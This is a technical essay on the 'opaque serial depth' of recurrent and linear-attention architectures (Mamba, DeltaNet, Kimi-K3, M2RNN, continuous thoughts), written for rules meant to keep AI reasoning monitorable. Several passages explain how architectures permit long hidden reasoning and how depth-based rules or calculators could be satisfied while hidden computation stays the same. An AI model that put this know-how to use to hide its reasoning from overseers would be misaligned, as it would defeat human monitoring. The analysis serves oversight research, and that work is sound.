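$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j$$

The state is a sum of the inputs from all past tokens, each multiplied by all the transitions since that token. TC0 circuits can add or multiply a long list of numbers in constant depth. Mamba's transitions are diagonal matrices, so their product splits into separate products of ordinary numbers. S4 uses the same transition at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix, which also takes constant depth.

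The theorem assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to precision that grows as any fixed power of the length, so more exact arithmetic would not remove the limit.

The sum and the token-by-token update are equal in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the two can differ slightly. Redwood Research lets a circuit round differently from the model or add numbers in a different order, as long as the model's outputs do not materially change.

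The theorem also seems to conflict with an earlier claim that linear state-space models can imitate any recurrent network, but Merrill and colleagues explain that that claim assumed infinitely many layers.

### Tracking five objects

The standard example of a problem beyond TC0 is keeping track of five objects as they change places. Suppose five numbered balls start in the positions that match their numbers, and a text describes swapping balls 1 and 3, then balls 3 and 5. The first swap puts ball 3 in position 1, so the second puts ball 5 there. If the order is reversed, ball 5 ends up in position 3. A light switch is much easier to track because only the number of flips matters.

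David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. So unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class, no fixed number of Mamba layers can track five objects through texts of every length. Merrill and colleagues find the same problem in more familiar tasks, including running a program that swaps variables and following a story in which people trade coins. They also translate the problem into chess, using sequences of legal moves that make two pieces change places. The translation works when the record gives only each move's starting and target squares. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the game easier to follow.

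To see what networks learn in practice, the researchers trained five kinds of model on three versions of the task. In each version, the model has to give the combined effect of all moves so far after every step. Each has 60 possible moves, so the versions differ only in the rule for combining moves. In the easiest version, combining moves means adding numbers and starting again from 0 at 60, so order doesn't matter. In the second, order matters but the problem is still in TC0. The third uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and it is as hard as the full problem. The training data always included all 3,600 pairs of moves, along with longer sequences. The researchers recorded how many layers each model needed to exceed 90 percent accuracy.

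An older kind of recurrent network, which applies a nonlinear function at every update, learned all three versions with a single layer at every sequence length tested. In the two versions where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. The theorem predicts this only for the third version. In the second, a constant-depth solution exists in principle, but either these designs cannot express it or training does not find it. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer and often needed fewer, so their state gave them some advantage.

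The experiments used small networks on artificial tasks, so they do not show how a large Mamba model would handle a story or a program. But they support the view that long sequential computation in Mamba has to go through the layers.

### Two ways past the limit

Merrill and colleagues describe two small changes that would let a one-layer state-space model track five objects. One is to apply a nonlinear function to the state at every update, but this turns the model into a traditional recurrent network and makes it much less clear how to compute the updates in parallel.

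The other is to let each token choose a full transition matrix, which can mix the numbers in the state. For example, a matrix can swap the first and third numbers, so multiplying the matrices in order tracks the balls. A test version called IDS4 learned all three tasks with one layer, as the traditional network did.

Updates that use full matrices can still be combined in a parallel scan, because the product of two matrices is another matrix, but each round takes more work. A parallel scan can also solve the five-object problem, since two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, and 32,768 shuffles combine in 15 rounds. A test of whether a model can track five objects would therefore put IDS4 in the same category as a traditional recurrent network, even though IDS4's depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

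### What Mamba-3 adds

The next version, Mamba-2, is simpler. It multiplies the state by a single factor between 0 and 1 instead of using a separate factor for each number in the state, which speeds up training. Such a factor can shrink the state but cannot flip its sign, and Mamba-2 fails even to learn whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with complex-valued states. A complex number can be pictured as an arrow on a flat surface, and multiplying it by another complex number can rotate the arrow. To tell odd from even, the layer gives the arrow a half turn at each 1 and leaves it alone at each 0. The arrow then points one way after an even number of 1s and the opposite way after an odd number. In general, each token determines how far the arrows turn.

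The researchers trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. In the scores below, random guessing gets about 0 and a perfect model gets 100. The arithmetic is modular, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock.

| Model | Odd or even | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.90 | 47.81 | 0.88 |
| Mamba-3 without rotations | 2.27 | 1.49 | 0.72 |
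| Mamba-3 | 100.00 | 98.51 | 87.75 |

The rotations account for the improvement, but they add little serial depth. A turn of 30 degrees followed by one of 50 is a turn of 80 degrees, so a circuit can find each total rotation by adding angles. Adding them for 32,768 tokens takes about 15 more levels per layer, and the circuit can then run the usual scan. Lahoti and colleagues also give a parallel form of the new update, which they use for training.

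The same property limits what the rotations can track. Turns on a flat surface give the same result in any order, but the result of shuffling five objects depends on the order of the shuffles. Lahoti and colleagues accordingly say that by "state tracking" they mainly mean tasks within TC0. Mamba-3 shows that a better update rule can give a model a useful ability while barely changing its depth.

Developers have reasons to use such layers other than hiding reasoning. In a speed test with 16,384 tokens, Mamba-3 took about a seventh as long as Llama-3.2-1B, a small transformer. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, the standard version of Mamba-3 averaged 56.4 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 55.4 percent for a transformer with the same training. But a fixed-size summary loses details, and on one test of extracting information from documents, Mamba-3 scored 23.4 and the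 transformer 58.4. Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use these layers mostly in hybrid models, which also contain some ordinary attention layers. A ban that covered Mamba would also cover those hybrids.

### Two estimates of Mamba's depth

The two groups that define opaque serial depth seem to disagree about Mamba. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound for networks with recurrent blocks:

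$$O((L + T)\log D)$$

*L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the number of values per token. A path through such a network can go up to the next layer at most *L* times and across to the next token at most *T* times, so the formula adds *L* and *T*. With the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives (26 + 32,768) × 11, or about 361,000. The corresponding formula for a transformer gives 26 × (15 + 11) = 676.

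Redwood Research, by contrast, describes Mamba's depth as "only moderately higher" than that of a comparable transformer. It reasons that a circuit can compute the next token from the earlier tokens in parallel, with some extra depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of earlier tokens.

Both statements are correct. DeepMind's formula covers recurrent blocks in general, including nonlinear ones, and follows the chain from token to token. For Mamba, it gives a valid but very loose upper bound. DeepMind defines depth by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size, so its definition allows the scan, as Redwood's does. The DeepMind paper also suggests that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures because recurrence should make long hidden reasoning possible. This argument applies much more strongly to nonlinear recurrence than to Mamba.

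Redwood gives no figure for a Mamba model, but as a rough estimate, adding a 30-level scan to each of the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B would raise its NLS depth from 1,954 to 2,734, or by 40 percent. A real Mamba layer would replace attention, which would remove some levels, but its own preparatory steps would add a few.

The extra depth can still be useful. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that one Mamba layer can compute some functions for which linear attention needs a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. They count how many input values a layer can multiply together. In a simplified model, one linear attention layer multiplies at most three, and *N* layers multiply at most 3ᴺ. Mamba's transitions depend on the input, so a single layer can multiply values from the whole text. For 1,000 tokens, linear attention would need at least seven layers to match it. The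 proof shows that a Mamba layer is not just a more efficient version of every attention layer, though it does not cover the standard form of attention.

### A calculator may miss the scan

DeepMind's automatic calculator could produce a far higher figure than either group's reasoning supports. It follows the operations as they appear in code written with JAX, a software library for numerical computing. The JAX function named "scan" is an ordinary loop that passes a state from one step to the next. According to the library's documentation, JAX turns it into a single "while" loop, so it is not the parallel scan described above.

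Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their calculator gives special treatment to operations that contain other operations, but they do not explain how it counts loops. If it multiplies the depth of one step by the number of steps, a Mamba layer written as a loop over 32,768 tokens would have a depth of at least 65,536. If it also treats each loop as a block that must finish before the next layer starts, 26 such layers would have a total depth of about 1.7 million. The same model written with a parallel scan would have a depth hundreds of times lower. Anyone using the calculator to enforce a rule would need to check by hand whether a loop could be computed in fewer sequential steps.

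### How a model runs and what it computes

Mamba processes tokens one by one when it generates text. For training, Lahoti and colleagues describe a method that divides the text into chunks, processes the tokens within each chunk in parallel and passes a state only from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 128 tokens, a text of 32,768 tokens takes 256 of these chunk-to-chunk steps, while a full parallel scan takes 15 rounds. All three methods produce the same outputs, apart from rounding.

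A rule about how a model runs might forbid it to carry an unread hidden state from one token to the next. Mamba would break this rule whenever it generated text, although a shallow circuit can recompute its hidden state from the written tokens. A developer could comply by discarding the state after each token and recomputing it from the text with a parallel scan. The model would be slower and more expensive to run, but it could do exactly as much hidden reasoning as before. An ordinary transformer would also break the rule, because it keeps a KV cache, and it could be made to comply in the same way.

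A rule about the function a model computes would measure Mamba's depth by the parallel scan, and so would restrict Mamba very little. To show that the scan can be used, a developer would need to show that each update uses the old state only by multiplying it by a transition computed from the layer's input. An inspector could check this in the design before training, because it holds whatever weights the model learns. The rule would still count Mamba's additional depth, but even the 40 percent in the rough calculation above is less than the growth Redwood forecasts for ordinary transformers over two years.

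## Linear attention and the delta rule: DeltaNet and Kimi-K3

Merging Mamba's updates takes little compute because each number in the state has its own factor. The original form of linear attention has an even simpler update. But its most successful variant, the delta rule, mixes the numbers in the state, so merging takes more compute. Developers already use the delta rule in large models, including Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

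### Attention without the softmax

Ordinary attention computes a query for each token, multiplies it entry by entry with each stored key, and adds the products to get a number called the match. The softmax then takes the exponential of each match and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to get the weights for an average of the values. Because of the exponential, the layer has to keep every key and compare each new query with all of them.

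Linear attention uses the match itself as the weight. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, show what this allows. If *q*ₜ is the query, *k*ᵢ the key and *v*ᵢ the value of token *i*, the output is

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_t$$

The sum in the large parentheses doesn't depend on the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total, *S*ₜ:

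$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

*S*ₜ is a table of numbers. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, the table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, however long the text is.

The layer now carries a hidden state from token to token, but this state is a plain sum, so a circuit can add the contributions of 32,768 tokens in 15 rounds. It can also skip the table, compare the query with all the keys at once and add up the weighted values, as ordinary attention does but without the softmax. The recurrence is therefore only one way to compute the output, and a ban that covered linear attention would forbid a simplified version of the attention it permits.

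### Correcting a stored entry

Linear attention only adds to its table, so it can't replace a value that is already there. Suppose the table holds the value 5 under some key, and a later token has the same key and the value 8. A query that matches this key then gets 13. Even different keys interfere once there are more tokens than numbers in a key.

The delta rule corrects the entry instead. The layer looks up what the table currently returns for the new key, compares it with the new value, and changes the table by a fraction β of the difference (the "delta"). With β = 1, the 5 becomes 8, and with β = ½ it becomes 6.5. For keys of length 1, the update is

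$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top = S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. Models built from such layers are called DeltaNets.

The updates can still be merged, although the first form of the equation makes them look sequential because the layer must read its memory before it can compute what to write. Merging works because, as the second form shows, the old state is only multiplied by a matrix, which the layer computes from its input alone, as Mamba does with its factors.

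### About 135 levels per layer

Write *M*ₜ for the matrix *I* − βₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ and *W*ₜ for the new entry βₜ*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ. Two updates then combine into one:

$$S_2 = S_0\,(M_1 M_2) + (W_1 M_2 + W_2)$$

Merging two of Mamba's updates takes a multiplication and an addition, but merging two delta-rule updates requires multiplying 128 × 128 matrices. Each entry of the resulting matrix is a sum of 128 products, which takes one level for the multiplications and seven for the sum. A parallel scan over 32,768 tokens takes 15 rounds, so the matrices *M* alone need 15 × 8 = 120 levels.

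The new entries take slightly longer because adding *W*₂ makes 129 terms instead of 128, which raises the sum from seven levels to eight. Each round then takes nine levels, and the scan takes 135. This is the fairer comparison with Mamba's 30, which also includes the addition. Both figures for the delta rule are upper bounds, and a circuit that exploited the simple form of the matrices might need fewer levels. Redwood Research gives no number for a single layer but describes the extra depth as "worse than for Mamba, but not much worse."

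By Redwood's count, a full-attention layer in Gemma 3 1B has 79 levels, 28 of which are for comparing tokens and averaging their values. A delta-rule scan and a final lookup in the table would take about 143 levels in place of those 28, for a total of about 194. On this rough estimate, a delta-rule layer is about two and a half times as deep as a full-attention layer. Doubling the context adds only nine levels.

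### Why real models take a longer route

Nobody trains a DeltaNet with the full scan just described, because it would take more than a thousand times as much arithmetic as updating the table token by token. It would also write out a complete table for every token, and Yang and colleagues point out that moving so much data in and out of memory is slow. But updating token by token leaves most of a modern chip idle, and the original DeltaNet had to be trained that way, which kept it small.

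Yang and colleagues adapted chunked training, a compromise that Mamba-3 also uses, to the delta rule. Within a chunk, the product of all the matrices *M* equals the identity minus a sum with one simple term per token, so the computer can store a few vectors per token instead of writing out the matrices. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 32,768 tokens takes 512 steps from chunk to chunk.

The longest chain of operations differs enormously between the three methods. These are rough counts for one layer:

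| Method | Steps in a row | Levels per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 32,768 | 11 | 360,448 |
| Chunks of 64 | 512 | 17 | 8,704 |
| Parallel scan | 15 | 9 | 135 |

The count for chunks leaves out the preparation inside them, which adds a few hundred levels once. An inspector who measured the training code would get a figure about 64 times too high, and one who measured the text-generation code would get a figure more than 2,000 times too high. Nobody has a commercial reason to build the shallowest circuit, so a rule based on depth would have to accept a circuit that exists only in theory.

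### Negative eigenvalues

The delta rule was meant to improve recall, but a small change also lets it track a changing situation. The change is to the eigenvalues of the matrix *M*, the factors by which it stretches the state along particular directions. The factor is 1 − β along the key and 1 along every direction perpendicular to it. In the original DeltaNet, β lies between 0 and 1, so no factor is negative.

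Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that a finite-precision linear recurrent model whose eigenvalues are all real and non-negative cannot perform the simple task of telling whether strings of arbitrary length contain an odd number of 1s. On a long run of 1s, the model's state either settles down or keeps growing, while the right answer changes with each additional 1.

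Their remedy is to double β, so that the factor along the key can be as low as −1. At β = 2 the update is a reflection. If the state has two numbers and the key is (0.71, −0.71), the reflection swaps the two numbers.

They trained models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 256. A score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy:

| Model | Odd or even | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
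|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Mamba, original | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, negative values allowed | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, original | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, negative values allowed | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

Negative values are enough to track whether a count is odd or even. Arithmetic also requires updates that combine different numbers in the state, which DeltaNet has but Mamba does not.

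The same researchers tried the five-object problem, which lies beyond TC0 if the usual conjecture holds. When each move swapped at most two objects, a single layer of the modified DeltaNet learned the task fully, while five layers of the original DeltaNet worked only slightly past the training length of 32 moves. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, so the restriction to swaps does not make the problem easier in principle. When each token could be any of the 120 rearrangements, however, every model failed before 30 moves, because one update per token is too few.

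Raising the limit on β from 1 to 2 doesn't add a level to the circuit, because the scan still multiplies 128 × 128 matrices. Grazzi and colleagues report that the change requires no extra computation. Earlier researchers had improved DeltaNet's state tracking by making its recurrence nonlinear, which made it hard to parallelize, but the nonlinearity turned out to be unnecessary. Leaving TC0 doesn't imply long serial computation either. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) treats PNC1, a class that extends the hardest problems in NC1 to arithmetic, as only slightly less parallelizable than transformers.

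### Several updates per token

*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) handles harder moves more directly, by applying the delta rule several times for each token, with a separate key, value and β for each update. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, and longer series can produce any rearrangement.

Siems and colleagues trained single-layer models on sequences of up to 128 moves and tested them on up to 512. With two updates per token, one layer could track three objects, and with four it could track five. Two updates were also enough for four objects, although the general theorem calls for three, because the 24 ways of rearranging four objects correspond to rotations in three-dimensional space, and two reflections can produce any such rotation. In a trained model, they found that one part of the layer worked this way, with both values of β close to 2. Stacking layers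 helped much less than adding updates. With one update per token, tracking three objects took three layers, and even five layers could not learn to track four.

Four updates per token make the recurrence four times as long, and running time grows in proportion, but the circuit's depth barely changes. A text of 32,768 tokens now involves 131,072 updates. Merging them takes 17 rounds instead of 15, which increases the depth from 135 levels to 153, or 13 percent. Under a rule that counted sequential updates, the same change would be a fourfold increase.

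A 2026 successor gets a similar effect from a single update. It builds on Kimi Delta Attention, the version of the delta rule that Moonshot AI uses. This version adds a gate, which shrinks the old memory before each correction:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The gate αₜ has a separate factor for each number in the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that this lets the layer preserve some features while quickly forgetting others. The older Gated DeltaNet instead shrinks the whole table by a single factor.

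*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lets these gate factors go down to −1 and β go up to 2. A negative gate factor supplies one reflection and the delta rule supplies the other, so one update can rotate the state. In one-layer tests, only the version with both changes kept working on three and four objects far beyond the training length of 32 moves, though its accuracy on four objects declined on long sequences. The modified layer ran at 96 to 97 percent of the original's speed.

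In theory, a single layer can track five objects if every move amounts to an even number of swaps. Ordinary training never reached this solution, but a model that started close to it did learn the task. If all 120 rearrangements of the objects are allowed, one layer is provably not enough under fairly natural assumptions, but three provably are enough.

Models also use the new range without being trained on puzzles. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters developed negative gates and large values of β during training, and rotations appeared mainly in its first two layers. How the model uses these rotations is unknown. It averaged 54.06 percent on standard language tests, against 54.09 for the unmodified design, so there is no sign yet that the rotations help with ordinary tasks.

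### Kimi-K3

Kimi-K3 combines Kimi Delta Attention with ordinary attention. *Complex KDA* gives the ratio as three delta-rule layers to one attention layer, and uses the same ratio in its own hybrid models. On the rough figures above, a delta-rule layer has 194 levels and an ordinary attention layer has 79, so the average is about 165, a little over twice the depth of an ordinary layer. The gate does not change this estimate, because a circuit can multiply it in as another matrix before the scan.

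In its survey of open models, Redwood likewise found that Kimi-K3 has a significantly higher NLS depth per layer than standard transformers. Redwood names it as the one recent exception to a long period in which open models hardly grew deeper. Redwood calls the increase "moderate, but not massive," and Kimi-K3 is still within Redwood's ceiling of 17,000 for open models.

Redwood still considers the change "somewhat concerning from a monitorability perspective", though probably less concerning than if Kimi-K3 had reached the same depth by stacking layers. It treats Kimi-K3 as a real borderline case, but attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in the definition.

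The distinction makes sense because an additional layer can carry out a different kind of step, applying new learned weights and nonlinear functions to the results of the layer below. In the pens problem, one layer could multiply and the next could subtract. The 135 levels of a scan only compute one long product of matrices, all of which the layer has fixed before the scan begins, so intermediate results cannot change the later steps. But the product can still represent thousands of successive changes to a situation, as the experiments with shuffled objects show, so the extra depth also contributes to the computation.

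It is less clear how much Kimi-K3 gains from this. In its standard form, Kimi Delta Attention has no negative eigenvalues, so by the theorem of Grazzi and colleagues these layers cannot tell whether a count is odd or even for inputs of arbitrary length. Changing the ranges of α and β would remove that obstacle without changing NLS depth, so depth does not reflect the one modification that most increases what these layers can track.

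### What developers would lose

These layers are attractive mainly because they save memory. For each token, an attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) whose keys and values have 128 numbers each adds 256 numbers to the KV cache. After 32,768 tokens, it has stored about 8.4 million numbers, 512 times as many as the fixed table of a delta-rule head. In many transformers, several heads share keys and values, which narrows the gap. If three quarters of a model's layers stop keeping a cache, the memory it needs for a very long text falls by nearly three quarters.

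*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes an open model in which each Gated DeltaNet layer carries a state of 1.05 MiB. This is smaller than the state of the sliding-window attention layer it replaces, even though that layer keeps only recent tokens. The model uses the version of Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues. Its developers found that hybrids improved faster than transformers as the models grew.

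Linear recurrence is also faster, because the work per token stays constant, while attention has to process a cache that grows with the sequence. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models with linear recurrence trained faster than transformers on long sequences.

Like Mamba-3, a model made only of delta-rule layers has weaker recall as a result. A DeltaNet with 3 billion parameters averaged 59.8 percent on a set of standard tests, while a transformer with the same training reached 62.3. The gap is much wider when a model has to find particular facts in a document. On one such test in the *Complex KDA* experiments, a model with only Kimi Delta Attention scored 30.4 percent, while one with ordinary attention in a quarter of its layers scored 64.8. Hybrids are useful because a few attention layers recover most of the lost detail while the other layers keep memory use low.

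Developers have found this persuasive. Siems and colleagues list recent models from Z.ai, Upstage and inclusionAI that use Kimi Delta Attention, as well as Moonshot's own, and Alibaba's Qwen team uses Gated DeltaNet. A ban on carrying a hidden state from token to token would cover all these models. Their developers could comply by going back to ordinary attention. If they wanted the depth back, they could add more layers, which Redwood regards as a more worrying source of depth than the recurrence.

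## Nonlinear recurrent layers and continuous thoughts

Mamba and the delta rule avoid long serial chains because each update only multiplies the old state by something the layer has computed from its input. Two other designs lack this property, and almost any ban on recurrence would cover both. Nonlinear recurrent layers put the old state through a nonlinear function at every token. Continuous thoughts go further and send the model's final hidden state back to its first layer. Both designs' hidden chains can grow with the number of tokens, but over 1,000 steps the chain for continuous thoughts is more than 300 times as long as the chain for nonlinear recurrent layers.

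### Why M2RNN's updates do not merge

Nonlinear recurrent networks are older than transformers. Developers largely dropped them for language because they were slow to train and predicted text less well. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, argue that the nonlinearity was never the main problem. The older networks carried too little from token to token, so M2RNN ("Matrix-to-Matrix RNN") gives them a table of numbers as their state, like that of linear attention:

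$$Z_t = \tanh(H_{t-1}W + k_t v_t^\top), \qquad H_t = f_t H_{t-1} + (1-f_t) Z_t$$

*H*ₜ₋₁ is the old table, *W* is a learned matrix that is the same for every token, and *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ is the new entry. Tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The gate *f*ₜ, which depends only on the layer's input, sets how much of the old table is kept.

As with the squared state in the discussion of Mamba, the nonlinear function keeps these updates from merging. For a single number, and without the gate, two updates give

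$$h_2 = \tanh\big(w\tanh(w h_0 + x_1) + x_2\big)$$

After eight tokens, the old state sits inside eight nested functions.

A circuit that instead listed how a stretch of text changes every possible state would be far too large. The state of one M2RNN head has 64 × 16 = 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits each, the list would need about 10⁴⁹³² rows, while Redwood Research allows a circuit only 10²⁶ gates.

### Up a layer or right one token

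By DeepMind's rules for counting depth, one M2RNN update has about nine levels: one to multiply, five to add 17 terms, one for tanh and two for the gate. Over 32,768 tokens, that makes about 295,000 levels, about 66 times the depth of all of Gemma 3 1B.

The bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for recurrent blocks is very loose for Mamba, but here merging cannot shorten the steps across the text. A hidden path can go up a layer or right one token, never back down, and each step sums over *D* numbers:

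$$O((L+T)\log D)$$

A path might follow layer 1 for the first half of the text, then move up to layer 2 for the second half, but it still takes only *T* steps to the right. Adding more nonlinear layers hardly raises the bound, and a single one is enough to reach it.

Developers are most likely to use a single nonlinear recurrent layer. A rule aimed at "mainly recurrent" models would miss a 40-layer hybrid with one M2RNN layer, although that layer alone can contribute a chain of sequential steps as long as the text.

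### What M2RNN gains from the nonlinearity

Mishra and colleagues tested state tracking by having models follow three objects as they were shuffled, training on sequences of 128 moves and testing on up to 512. M2RNN and the GRU, an older nonlinear network, stayed at or above 99.5 percent accuracy at every length. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues failed to learn the task. A gated DeltaProduct with two updates per token was nearly perfect up to 256 moves but got worse beyond that, although Siems and colleagues had reported success up to 512 with their own version.

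The three-object problem is an easy case because it lies within TC0. The experiment therefore shows that nonlinear layers learn a rule that generalizes to longer sequences, but it doesn't show that they can do what transformers provably can't. For that stronger claim, Mishra and colleagues offer a proof that M2RNN can represent anything an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network can.

They also trained language models with 7 billion parameters (1.1 billion active per token) on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other two columns show average scores on standard tests and on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs.

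| Model | Perplexity | Standard tests | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 14.94 | 61.76 | 11.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 13.51 | 64.64 | 23.1 |
| Same hybrid with one M2RNN layer | 13.07 | 65.80 | 30.4 |
| Same hybrid with five M2RNN layers | 12.85 | 65.66 | 31.2 |
| M2RNN hybrid | 13.00 | 65.56 | 24.6 |

One nonlinear layer provided most of the benefit and slowed training by at most 6 percent. But in a hybrid built on Mamba-2, a single M2RNN layer lowered the LongBench score from 18.8 to 13.1. A model made only of M2RNN layers trains slowly on long texts because its layers must process the tokens in order. Its training speed fell by two thirds when the context grew from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

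State size made a large difference, as Mishra and colleagues had predicted. In smaller models, enlarging the state from 1,360 numbers to 86,016 and adding the gate lowered perplexity from 33.45 to 22.97.

The extra depth is limited because every step along the chain applies the same small matrix and the same squashing function, and results from higher layers never feed back into the chain. In the pens problem, an M2RNN layer could keep a running record of the stock, but it could not pass a product computed at layer 30 to a subtraction at layer 10.

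### Guessing all the states at once

There is a way to compute some nonlinear recurrences in parallel after all. Lim and colleagues introduced a method called DEER, and Danieli and colleagues published the same idea at about the same time under the name DeepPCR. It starts with a guess at the state after every token. Close to any guess, a curve such as tanh looks almost like a straight line, so the method replaces each update *f*ₜ with its straight-line approximation:

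$$s_t^{\text{new}} = f_t(s_{t-1}^{\text{old}}) + J_t\,(s_{t-1}^{\text{new}} - s_{t-1}^{\text{old}})$$

*J*ₜ contains the derivatives of the update at the old guess. Each new state now depends on the previous new state only through multiplication by *J*ₜ, so a parallel scan can compute all the new states together. The method then repeats with these states as its next guess. In the worst case it needs as many rounds as there are tokens, so it saves nothing over processing the tokens one at a time.

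Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, worked out when it converges quickly. The answer depends on what happens to a small disturbance of the state, which the largest Lyapunov exponent measures:

$$\lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\log\lVert J_T J_{T-1}\cdots J_1\rVert$$

If λ is −0.1, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 100 tokens. If λ is +0.1, it grows by the same factor. Errors in the guess therefore die out when λ is negative, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length. Each round contains a scan, so the total time is proportional to (log *T*)², provided that any initial growth in the errors doesn't increase with the length of the sequence. When λ is positive, a tiny error early in the text ruins the guess for everything after it. *Unifying Optimization and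 Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to these methods, uses the same criterion.

Gonzalez and colleagues tried the method on nine chaotic systems over 30,000 steps. It needed all 30,000 rounds for the Lorenz system, a simplified model of moving air. It needed only three for a stable version of that system, in which measurements keep pulling the state back to the right path. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since the method took 4,243 rounds on another system with an exponent of +0.16, which is slow but far from the worst case.

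Danieli and colleagues used the same method to train ParaRNN, a nonlinear recurrent language model with 7 billion parameters. They kept it stable by limiting the size of its weight matrices.

### Whether the shorter route should count

If ten rounds were enough for an M2RNN layer, the depth would fall from 294,912 levels to about 1,000. Merging two straight-line updates takes about six levels, because each row of the table evolves separately and has only 16 numbers. A scan over 32,768 tokens then takes about 90 levels, and a full round takes about 100.

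The definitions allow this in principle. DeepMind defines depth for a network with particular weights, and Redwood Research accepts any circuit that doesn't materially change the model's outputs. A developer with a trained and stable model could therefore present the solver, run for a fixed number of rounds, as the circuit.

The developer can show much less before training. Whether the solver converges depends on what the model learns, and Mishra and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a given design will need. M2RNN doesn't force λ to be negative. There is also no general shortcut, because parallel processors speed up linear recurrences but not nonlinear ones built from rational functions of degree above one, a result Gonzalez and colleagues trace to Hyafil and Kung in the 1970s.

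A developer can guarantee fast convergence by designing the layer to be stable, but this limits its memory. If disturbances shrink from every possible state, any two starting states end up practically the same, and the layer gradually loses information about its distant past. It can't track shuffled objects through a text of unlimited length, because that requires keeping different histories distinct. ParaRNN also lets each unit of its state evolve separately. According to Mishra and colleagues, this substantially reduces what it can express.

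So the layers that come with a guarantee are also the least able to sustain a long hidden computation, and a rule can reasonably assign them a low depth. For any other nonlinear layer, the rule should count depth token by token unless the developer can show that a fixed number of rounds reproduces the outputs on every input. An average over test texts would not be enough, because unusual cases matter most for monitoring.

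### Continuous thoughts: paths that also go down

Coconut, the 2024 method from Meta, removes the restriction that M2RNN keeps, because each continuous thought lets a hidden path drop from the top layer to the bottom and climb again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the bound as

$$O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}\,(\log T + \log D))$$

where *T*cot is the number of continuous thoughts. The number of layers now multiplies the number of steps. With Gemma 3 1B as the underlying model and DeepMind's way of counting, 1,000 steps give roughly these depths:

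| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 1,000 written tokens | 4,490 | 4,490 |
| With one M2RNN layer added | 4,490 + 1,000 × 9 | 13,490 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 × 4,490 | 4,490,000 |

Redwood's method gives a depth of 1,954,000 for the continuous thoughts. This is more than 100 times the depth of any open model that reasons in text, even though the underlying model is tiny by current standards.

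Each step is also far more powerful, because it runs through every layer with all the learned weights, and the next step can start from any result it produces. A model could do the multiplication in the pens problem in one thought, the subtraction in the next and the division in a third, as it would in writing.

The original experiments used about half a dozen continuous thoughts, far fewer than 1,000 steps. Hao and colleagues at Meta trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on worked solutions while gradually replacing the written steps with continuous thoughts. On grade-school math problems it scored 34.1 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for the same model with a written chain of thought. On logic puzzles that require searching through a network of statements, it scored 97.0 percent, compared with 77.5 percent with a written chain of thought. Hao and colleagues suggested that a continuous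 thought can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain of thought must continue with just one.

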